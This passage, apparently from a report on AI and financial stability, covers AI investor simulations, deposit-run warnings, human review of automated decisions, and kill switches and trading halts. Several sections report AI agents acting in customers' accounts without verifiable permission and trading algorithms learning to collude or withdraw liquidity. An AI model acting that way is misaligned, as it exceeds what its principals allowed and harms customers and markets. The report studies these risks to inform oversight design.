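Anand and colleagues also ran the game with DeepSeek's R1 language model, using a separate call for each investor. The model worked from a description of the game instead of learning by trial and error. Adding default risk made almost no difference because the model calculated average payoffs correctly.

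They were much worse at coordinating. When θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, some redeemed and others stayed, although all had received the same prompt and the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. In their written reasoning at θ = 0.55, some expected the others to choose the best outcome for everyone, and stayed. Others expected a rush for safety, or planned for the worst case, and redeemed. They mostly agreed on how many redemptions would make staying a mistake, but not on how many to expect.

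The investors reasoned more alike when their information was less precise. When each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all used the same kind of rule, redeeming if the estimate fell below a threshold. In one run at θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. Q-learning investors with equally noisy estimates redeemed more than theory predicts, though some always stayed.

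Fewer language-model investors redeemed when the prompt described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund. The paper suggests that financial language may make the model more cautious, but it doesn't test this explanation directly.

So the same fund can be stable with one kind of investor and fragile with another. With default risk and θ = 0.8, the language-model investors stay invested, while the Q-learning investors end up redeeming. A fund manager who estimates withdrawals only from the quality of the fund's assets would miss this difference. The experiment used one language model and never mixed the two kinds of investor, so it doesn't show what would happen in a real fund, where people would also be deciding whether to redeem.

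### From fund redemptions to deposit runs

A bank faces a similar problem when depositors expect others to withdraw. In his November 16, 2026 speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that AI agents might detect better interest rates or signs of financial trouble and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He thought such runs could happen within minutes, according to now Finance's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026).

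Speed can turn a manageable outflow into a crisis. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in cash and can raise another $500 million a day, and customers withdraw $2 billion. If they withdraw it evenly over ten days, the bank pays out $200 million a day, which is less than it can raise. If they withdraw it all within ten minutes, the bank is $1 billion short.

There are good reasons to doubt this will happen soon. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Deposit insurance also gives most small customers little reason to flee a failing bank. But an agent could still move insured money to earn more interest, and thousands of agents could do that at once without anyone panicking.

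Barr said large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission. He called for banks to verify the customer's consent to specific actions and for technical limits on what agents can do. These checks could also slow a run, unless customers grant broad permission in advance.

The fund experiment supports only part of Barr's warning. Anand and colleagues argue that their findings apply to bank runs, but their investors all choose at once, so none can see others withdraw. The language models did not rush to withdraw when the fund was sound, but they made withdrawals hard to predict when its prospects were middling, which is a problem for a bank deciding how much cash to hold.

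### Collusion and the supply of liquidity

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed how firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). One theme was that a trading system told only to maximise profit might collude or destabilise markets, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024). In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

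In November 2026 he warned more broadly that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). This is still a claim about what could happen, so it doesn't contradict what he said in 2025.

Collusion and poor liquidity could come from the same learning process, though none of the experiments above tests this. If market makers' algorithms learn not to undercut each other, the gap between their buying and selling prices stays wide and every investor pays more to trade. A market maker's algorithm that has lost heavily in a few volatile hours may learn to stop quoting whenever volatility rises. Such hours are rare, so it would have few chances to correct this.

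### Do these results depend on long training in small, stable markets?

Real traders rarely face the same rivals under the same rules for hundreds of thousands of rounds. In a workshop discussion of work by Dou and colleagues, Yang (2025) notes that the paper studies how the algorithms behave once learning has stabilised. In a real market, firms may replace their models long before they reach that point.

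This objection is weaker for systems that make decisions more often. At one decision per trading day, 500,000 rounds would take about 2,000 years, so no fund investor could learn this way from experience. At one decision per second, the same number of rounds would take about 21 trading days.

Firms can also train their systems in simulators, which can run through many trading periods quickly. But real rivals may respond differently from the simulated ones a system learned to punish, so price-trigger collusion may not carry over to a real market. The shared bias seems more likely to carry over because it comes from each system's own bad luck. Two firms could train their systems separately and both bring the bias to the market on the first day.

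Longer training made the fund investors' decisions worse. At θ = 0.8, they first learned to stay in the fund, then gradually returned to redeeming. Faster learners reversed sooner, and the slowest were still staying when the simulation ended. A tester who stopped early would have approved a system that later failed. The researchers say that constant exploration would correct the bias, but they consider it unrealistic because exploration costs money. That objection is weaker for a system trained in a simulator, where bad decisions lose no money, than for one that keeps learning with real money.

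Collusion is also not limited to Q-learning. Anand and colleagues cite experiments in which more complex reinforcement-learning systems colluded, and others in which language models colluded when setting prices. The language-model investors in their own experiment needed no training, so the objection about long training doesn't apply to them.

The number of traders may matter less than it seems. In the example, holding back pays if ρ is at least 0.53 with two informed traders, or 0.75 with ten. If rounds are seconds apart, a profit in the next round is worth almost as much as one now, so ρ is close to 1 and either condition is easy to meet. Changing conditions and random orders are probably bigger obstacles, because they make it hard to tell whether anyone has cheated. A tester can add both to the simulation, replace some of the traders partway through, and check whether the high profits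 last.

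## What human review of automated decisions achieves

Simulations can expose some faults before a system goes live, but others appear only in use, and firms usually rely on people to catch those. Firms often call any such arrangement a "human in the loop", although the people may be doing one of four different jobs.

### Four jobs with one name

| Job | What the person must see | What the person must know | Time available |
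|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | The proposed trade or loan, its total value and the existing position | Enough to form an independent opinion | As long as the decision can wait |
| Watching the system, with power to intervene | Live positions and losses, and a short list of serious alerts | What normal activity looks like and how to stop the system | Until losses become intolerable |
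| Handling flagged exceptions | The full file and the reason for the flag | Things the model's data leave out | Minutes to days per case |
| Reviewing afterwards | A random sample of decisions and their results | How much of a result could be luck | Days to months, usually too late to undo the decision |

Approval takes the most labour. At three minutes per decision, approving 1,000 decisions takes 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six people.

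Having people review only the cases where the model has low confidence takes fewer reviewers, but they never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Human review can also do harm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender whose model sends uncertain applications to a loan officer. If the model leans towards approval and the officer refuses, the applicant is worse off than if the model had decided alone. If officers refuse some ethnic groups more often, for example, human review adds discrimination.

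Reviewing decisions afterwards can stop a mistake from recurring, but luck makes trading results hard to judge. Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, built an artificial stock market in which the best algorithm made the right decision 55% of the time, compared with 50% for doing nothing. The standard error of a success rate over n independent trades is about 50/√n percentage points, so a reviewer would need about 400 trades before that five-point advantage was twice the standard error.

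### Citigroup's mistaken order of May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had people approving and monitoring orders on the morning of May 2, 2022, a UK public holiday. A person made the original mistake, but firms use the same kinds of warnings and monitoring desks to supervise automated trading. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, both investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a detailed timeline, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds details about the alerts.

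A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created $444 billion of orders across 349 different shares. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the total value, but its price feed was down. The software used a price of −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale.

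At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could not override 65 of them, which blocked orders worth $248 billion. The trader dismissed the rest with one click, without scrolling. A second pop-up showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

An algorithm began selling the shares in small pieces. It also generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk that received them was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate them. Staff there were phoning other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

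By then the trader had stopped the selling. At 9:07 the trader looked at a screen showing the firm's overall exposure, saw that something was wrong, and found the error. The trader tried several times to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10:30. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

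The selling lasted 13 minutes and 50 seconds, so Citigroup lost an average of about $58,000 per second. Faster reflexes would have made little difference, because a person can press a button roughly a quarter of a second after seeing a light, and a delay that short would have cost about $14,000. Nobody at the firm recognised the error for more than ten minutes, and cancelling the order took another three and a half. At the average rate, the algorithm sold about $350 million of shares between 9:07 and the cancellation. A clear alert in the first minute could have prevented most of the loss.

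Automatic controls did far better than the monitoring desks, blocking or suspending orders worth about $418 billion.

### When a second look is worth its cost

A reviewer can also turn a good decision into a bad one. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches six of the errors but also wrongly reverses 3% of the 990 good decisions, or about 30. The number of bad decisions rises from 10 to 34. Review still pays if

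6 × cost of a missed error > 30 × cost of a wrong reversal,

so a missed error must cost more than five times as much as a wrong reversal, even before the firm pays the reviewer.

More generally, let p be the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f the share of good decisions the reviewer reverses. Review pays if

cost of a missed error / cost of a wrong reversal > f(1 − p) / (cp).

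In the earlier lending example, a default cost 45% of the loan and the lender's margin was 3%. Approving a borrower who defaults therefore costs about 15 times as much as refusing one who would have repaid, so reviewing approvals is well worth the expense. For an agent selling shares in a falling market, wrongly blocking a sale may cost about as much as letting a bad one through. When the two costs are that close, the same reviewer does more harm than good.

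The result depends heavily on how common errors are among the cases the reviewer sees. The table keeps the reviewer's skill the same throughout.

| Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Good decisions reversed | Cost ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions, 10 wrong | 6 | 30 | 5 |
| 100 flagged decisions, 8 wrong | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 decisions in a crisis, 100 wrong | 60 | 27 | 0.45 |

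Good flags therefore make review much more worthwhile, even though two of the original ten errors never reach the reviewer. Review is most valuable when the model is failing, as a lending model might in a recession unlike any in its training data. But reviewers can also perform worse in a crisis, because they have more cases to read and less time for each.

### Why reviewers miss errors and reverse good decisions

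Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 flying experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes a more recent experiment that compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a person. The two were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles, but participants did not know which recommendations were wrong. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to delegate the decision completely, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust its recommendation. But they adjusted the algorithm's recommendations less often than the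 person's, even though the two sets were almost identical. Human oversight made people more willing to use the algorithm and more confident in the result, but it made the decisions less accurate.

Better software alone may not fix automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites psychological research showing that it also depends on the person's motivation, the organisation and the working conditions. The same person can also trust one part of a system too much and another too little, as when the Citigroup trader believed a single wrong number and dismissed hundreds of correct warnings within minutes.

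Fatigue lowers the quality of review too. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 small-business loans that a Chinese lender approved in 2024. An AI recommended whether to approve each loan and on what terms, and a loan officer made the final decision. The paper compares the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. On average, officers added profit equal to 0.21% of the loan's value. Their contribution was 0.23 percentage points lower in the busiest hours of the day than at other times, and 0.39 points lower around national holidays. Both drops are larger than the average gain. These officers were approving loans, so the study is weaker evidence about people who watch screens for rare events.

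People who rely on a system may also lose the skill to check it, but the evidence for this in finance is thin. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which recruiters screened résumés less well because they trusted a high-quality AI too much. That shows a loss of attention, which could become a loss of skill if it continued for years. At the Chinese lender, AI made all the decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, and then officers took over again. Comparing the officers' performance before and after that period would have tested for skill loss more directly, but Chen and colleagues compare them only with the AI. Even so, when Patel surveyed 78 senior people in or close to financial services for *It's still not magic*, gaps in talent or knowledge ranked third among the AI risks they named.

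Other reviewers have the opposite problem and reject good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a loan or a job. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants. Their pay depended on how much money a chosen borrower had returned in an earlier experiment, or how many sums a chosen worker had done correctly. About a third worked alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

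Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI than they did with their own choices. Yet even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more than the group without AI. They followed the fair and the discriminatory AI equally often. Those working alone tended to favour women, while those with the discriminatory AI tended to favour men, so the reviewers still absorbed some of its bias.

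Gaudeul and Giannetti found similar distrust in their artificial stock market. Participants could trade three times a day for three weeks. They spent one week trading alone and another with an algorithm, then chose whether to use it in the last week. They traded better with the algorithm, even when they could override it, but most chose not to keep it. Those who had done well on their own, which could easily have been luck, were less likely to adopt it.

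Participants were more willing to use the algorithm if they could override it. This is an advantage of human control, since a good algorithm doesn't help investors who refuse to use it. But overrides can also bring back human mistakes. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, found that human traders sell shares that have gained value more readily than those that have lost it, while trading algorithms as a group sell both at nearly the same rate.

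### When people and AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It combines results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measures differences in performance with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

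| People and AI together, compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |

AI usually helped people, but on average a firm that cared only about performance would have done better to use the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better. Two experiments with the same design had opposite results. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people who saw the AI's answers reached only 69%. In the other, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better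 at knowing when to trust the AI.

These experiments used older systems, and the results varied widely. As AI improves, it will probably outperform people working alone at more tasks, so more human-AI combinations would do worse than the AI on its own. A crisis could reverse this for a while if it made the model worse than an experienced person, but reviewers would have to notice the change while it was happening.

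Newer studies of lending and investment are more encouraging, though none shows people clearly outperforming the automated system. Yang and colleagues worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans, and it predicted defaults with 73% accuracy. 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, once before and once after seeing the network's risk rating, and decided the final advice.

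The bankers' final recommendations agreed with the AI's 70% of the time. They were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but this difference could easily be chance, since the reported p-value of 0.23 implies a 95% range from roughly 8 points worse to 2 points better. So the bankers changed a lot of the advice without measurably improving it, and the study is too small to rule out that they made it somewhat worse.

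The Chinese loan officers seem to have done better than the AI. Their loans earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms, and 57% of their decisions beat the AI's. But they also put more money at risk, approving an average of 161,846 yuan per loan when the AI had recommended 126,947. Average profit was 8.1% of the average loan for the officers and an estimated 9.5% for the AI.

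The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms, which called for smaller, shorter and more expensive loans. It covers only loans that officers approved, so it leaves out good borrowers they refused. The conclusion that officers add value on average is therefore less certain than the finding that their value varies greatly from loan to loan.

### What people can add

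A loan officer's main advantage is information the model doesn't have. The Chinese lender's AI used 20,000 variables, yet officers added more value when their notes covered support from the borrower's family (0.46% of the loan more) or explained a lawsuit or an odd cash flow (0.44% more). One officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. HIIG, a German research institute, also concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

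Personal knowledge can also mislead. Officers who shared the borrower's hometown added 1.0 percentage points less. Officers did worst with borrowers who also had loans elsewhere, adding 1.5 points less, probably because the AI is better at analysing that kind of data. A lender could use these results to decide which applications to send to people.

People can also reason about situations with no precedent in the data. A model trained on US mortgages from 2020 might predict few defaults in any recession, but a loan officer could remember that many borrowers were allowed to pause payments that year, and adjust for it. This is a plausible reason to keep people involved in a crisis, but none of the experiments above tested reviewers in one.

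The third argument is that a person can take responsibility, but being involved in a decision does not always make someone feel responsible for it. *Who Leads the Trade?* describes a trading simulation in which 88 people worked with an algorithm over 1,320 trials. They took much of the responsibility for gains but far less for losses. A firm should therefore decide who is accountable before anything goes wrong. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

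A human presence can also make advice more persuasive without making it better. In the second part of the German study, customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, especially for risky loans. A follow-up experiment suggested that they did so out of emotional trust, not because they thought the advice was better. This helped customers because the advice was mostly good, but if the model had been wrong, the banker's involvement could have increased their losses.

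### Where review is under strain, and what helps

The Bank of England's AI Consortium brings together people from banks, technology companies and universities. On February 9, 2026, members said that keeping a human in the loop "may become increasingly strained" as firms adopt AI agents and move them from the back office to dealing with markets (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). One member thought errors could be hard to detect because of their number and variety. Firms might then have to monitor a system's individual components in real time instead of its outputs.

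Members also discussed how faster decisions could leave too little time to escalate a problem, even at a firm with a kill switch. Some asked whether this was new compared with older algorithmic trading. Others replied that AI systems can give different answers to the same input and operate on a larger scale. These were members' opinions, not the Bank's policy, and the minutes contain no data. But Citigroup's staff were too slow for even a conventional algorithm that was meant to spread its selling over a whole day.

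Fewer and clearer alerts would help. Citigroup had already lost $2.7 million in May 2018 after staff did not notice an alert about a rejected sell order until the market had closed. The PRA notes that the monitoring screen did not rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff worked through them in sequence. A screen with "total value $444 billion, intended value $58 million" at the top would have been more useful than 711 separate warnings, though the software would have needed a reliable record of what the trader intended.

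Reviewers also need practice catching mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes cases known to be wrong. A firm can add such cases to ordinary work to measure the catch rate c in the formula above. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, c is about 60%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Repeating the test at the end of a shift would show how much fatigue affects c. For people who supervise trading, a drill should run until someone has cancelled the orders in a test system, because that step took minutes at Citigroup.

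AI can help reviewers find evidence instead of recommending an answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people checking debt cases that creditors win because the borrower doesn't respond. People with the assistant were more accurate and worked 24% to 34% faster. They raised fewer false alarms (a lower f in the review arithmetic), with no sign that they missed more real problems (a lower c).

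Giving people only the cases that suit them may also help. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) cites image-classification experiments in which people and AI did better together only when the AI passed work to people, and a field experiment on microloans in which people added value only when they had both extensive information and an explanation from the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant benefit on average, so a lender should test them on its own cases.

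Better incentives can reduce one problem and worsen another. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began judging officers on their default rates as well as the number of loans they approved. The harm from hometown ties fell from 1.6% of the loan to 0.3%. But the harm from busy hours rose from zero to 0.6%, perhaps because officers were now trying to examine each loan more carefully in the same time. To prevent this, the lender would probably have needed to reduce their workload as well.

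Reviewers need real authority to disagree with the AI. Patel argues that human intervention works only if people have the time, expertise, authority and confidence to challenge the system. In follow-up interviews, the professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. People paid by the number of cases they process earn less if they check each one carefully. Similarly, someone monitoring a trading system may hesitate to stop it if a mistaken stop could end their career. The firm should therefore say in advance which losses or alerts justify a stop, and should not punish reasonable false alarms.

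## Pre-set limits, kill switches and trading halts

Code can carry out some of these stops without waiting for anyone. A person chooses a pre-set limit when there is time to think, and a program applies it during a crisis. The drawback is that the person has to guess what the crisis will look like.

### From the model to the market

The table starts with the controls closest to the model and ends with those that cover the whole US market.

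| Control | Trigger | Who acts, and how fast | Open orders and positions | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and position limits | An order is too large, too far from the market price, or would make a position too big | The firm's or broker's code, before the order leaves | Code rejects the order; existing positions stay | The next order within the limits goes through |
| Loss limit | Losses reach a set amount | The firm's code, as soon as it has current prices | Code blocks new orders or sells the positions, depending on the design | A risk manager resets it |
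| Kill switch | A person or an automatic alarm detects a fault | Milliseconds for code, often minutes for a person | Open orders are cancelled; positions stay | A person, ideally after finding the cause |
| Single-share price band | The price stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds | The exchange that lists the share | Treatment of orders varies by exchange; positions stay | An auction after five or ten minutes |
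| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | All US share and options exchanges, almost at once | Treatment of orders varies by exchange; positions stay | Auctions after 15 minutes, or the next day after a 20% fall |

A position limit has to count unfilled orders as well as shares already held. Suppose an agent may hold up to 100,000 shares and has 80,000. It sends five buy orders for 20,000 shares each within a second. If the code checks each order only against the current holding, all five pass, and the agent could end up with 180,000 shares.

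A loss limit needs reliable prices and acts only after losses have begun. Like the fund's 5% selling rule, it can't prevent a larger loss if the price falls overnight. A kill switch should be outside the trading program, for example at the broker's connection to the exchange, because a faulty program may not respond to an instruction to stop.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes its failure in detail. No AI was involved, but the case shows what happens when a fast program is allowed to trade and nothing outside the program enforces a limit.

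Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones. It still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody retested Power Peg afterward. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation.

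From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. When the eighth server then received orders carrying the reused flag, it kept sending small orders because it no longer detected when the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

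Senior staff saw a large position building in an internal account at the open. But their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

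When the orders stopped, Knight had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions. The SEC fined it $12 million in the agency's first case under its market access rule.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's purchases and short sales added together, but had not connected it to the code that sent orders. The positions grew to $6.65 billion in about 2,700 seconds, an average of roughly $2.5 million per second. At that rate, a connected limit would have stopped the router within about a second. A limit on purchases minus short sales would have been much weaker, because the two nearly cancelled out, leaving a net position of only $350 million.

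The SEC also suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That check would have caught the fault without anyone having to choose the right dollar limit. A kill switch would have helped only if someone had used it early, since it would have left Knight with the long and short positions it had already built up.

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier. After a disaster recovery test in October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

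### A price-band pause, worked through

If a firm's own controls fail, the exchange's limits are the next safeguard. In the US, the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan sets these limits for individual shares. It defines a reference price as the average price of trades over the past five minutes. The reference price is updated at most every 30 seconds, and only if the new average differs from the current one by at least 1%. Most large companies' shares may not trade more than 5% above or below the reference price. For most other shares the limit is 10%, and some limits double near the close.

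Suppose a large company's share has traded at $100 for five minutes, so its band runs from $95 to $105. Heavy selling then takes the price down to $95 in one minute. If trades are spread evenly over time, the five-minute average is

(4 × 100 + 1 × 97.50) / 5 = $99.50.

That is less than 1% below $100, so the band stays where it is. The cheapest offer to sell is now at $95 and can't go lower. Trading continues if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares offered at that price or the sellers cancel. Otherwise the listing exchange pauses trading for five minutes, which it can extend by another five. The pause starts about 75 seconds after the selling began.

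Now suppose the price falls by $1 a minute for 20 minutes. After the first five minutes, the average always equals the price from two and a half minutes earlier.

| Minutes | Price | Five-minute average | Lower band (95% of average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 5 | $95 | $97.50 | $92.63 |
| 10 | $90 | $92.50 | $87.88 |
| 20 | $80 | $82.50 | $78.38 |

The 1% rule can leave the band up to about 90 cents higher than the table shows, but that is still below the price, so the share loses a fifth of its value without triggering a pause. Under these assumptions, a steady fall has to reach roughly 1.6% a minute to trigger a pause. The falling average also helped the headline crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation avoid triggering a pause.

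Another gap appears when buyers withdraw. If the highest bid is $94 but the lowest asking price is still $96, nobody can sell to that bidder, and the 15-second clock doesn't start. The listing exchange may pause trading if it looks abnormal, but someone has to decide to do so.

A firm can guard against a slow fall in price by setting its own limit from a fixed price, such as the previous close. US exchanges are using fixed bands for the overnight trading they were due to begin on December 6, 2026. The SEC approved these bands in August in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Under the exchanges' proposal, described in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the lower band is 20% below the closing price or the last sale price at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. A share that closed at $100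 and last sold at $96 can therefore fall to $76.80 overnight. If the listing exchange halts trading in the share, trading doesn't resume until the overnight session ends at 4 a.m.

With bands this wide, firms have to rely heavily on their own limits. Overnight trading made up only 0.8% of total volume in the second quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), and analysts expect larger price swings overnight than during the day. An agent can trade during those hours while its owner is asleep.

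### Market-wide circuit breakers in March 2020

A market-wide circuit breaker measures the fall from the previous day's close, so a slow decline during the day can't lower its reference price. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

The first trigger was hit on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, during the COVID crash. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) says that all of the more than 9,000 listed securities halted promptly, and that every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Futures took longer to halt because the futures exchange stopped trading manually after hearing about each halt on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts were traded. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived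 after the halts began.

Open orders caused confusion. On March 18, three of Cboe's four share exchanges accepted new orders throughout the halt. The fourth rejected new orders in the securities it listed until five minutes before the reopening. Whether older orders remained open depended on each customer's settings. An automated system therefore has to check which of its orders still exist before it trades again.

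The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market, since prices swung less after each reopening. This is weak evidence, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when trading is usually most volatile anyway, and nobody knows what would have happened without them. The group was also made up of the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, with advisers from trading and investment firms, so it was partly judging its members' own system. On all four days the index later fell below the level at which trading had stopped.

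### August 24, 2015: pauses that broke a link

On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times. Financial Advisor reported that the usual number was under ten a day. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs) and similar products. An ETF holds a basket of shares and trades like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

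That link depends on both the ETF and its underlying shares trading. When the New York Stock Exchange opened, safeguards against extreme moves kept nearly half of ETFs' underlying shares from trading, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Traders couldn't tell what the ETFs' holdings were worth, and ETF prices plunged. But missing share prices can't be the whole explanation, because some ETFs that held only Nasdaq shares also swung widely, even though those shares had opened on time.

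In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) found that heavy trading and a withdrawal of waiting orders both contributed to that day's ETF trading pauses. The quarter of ETFs with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter with the largest drops in liquidity were five times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Of the 231 ETFs in the sample that paused, 180 did so in the first 15 minutes, even though the price bands that trigger a pause were then twice as wide as later in the day.

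Many exchange-traded products paused repeatedly, with 1,058 pauses across the 327 affected products, an average of more than three each. One market participant quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said the five-minute pauses were too short for the underlying markets to stabilise. According to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed most ETFs, limited how far prices could move in its reopening auctions, which left many orders unfilled and slowed the recovery.

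Later changes addressed some of this. By March 2020, NYSE Arca and one other exchange had a rule that extended an auction when its price limits left orders unmatched. The MWCB Working Group found that ETFs on these exchanges were less likely to pause again after reopening than those on Nasdaq, which had no such rule at the time. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that a change to the first reference price of the day cut the number of pauses by more than 75%. Many of the earlier pauses were probably false alarms.

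Price bands still seem better than no limits. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, short-lived price reversals were rarer under the bands than before US exchanges had any such limits. But they compared two periods, so other changes in the market could explain part of the difference.

### China, January 2016, and the magnet effect

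China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On January 4, 2016, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% by 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later and ended for the day at 1:33. On January 7, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying it had amplified volatility, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2016).

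Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so make the halt more likely. Suppose a fund has to raise cash today. It sees a 30% chance that the market will close early, which would force it to sell tomorrow, at a price it expects to be 4% lower. Waiting costs 1.2% on average. If selling everything at once costs an extra 0.5% in price impact, the fund does better to sell immediately. Other funds face the same choice, and their sales push the chance of an early close above 30%. The incentive to rush is much weaker before a 15-minute halt, because the fund can still sell the same day.

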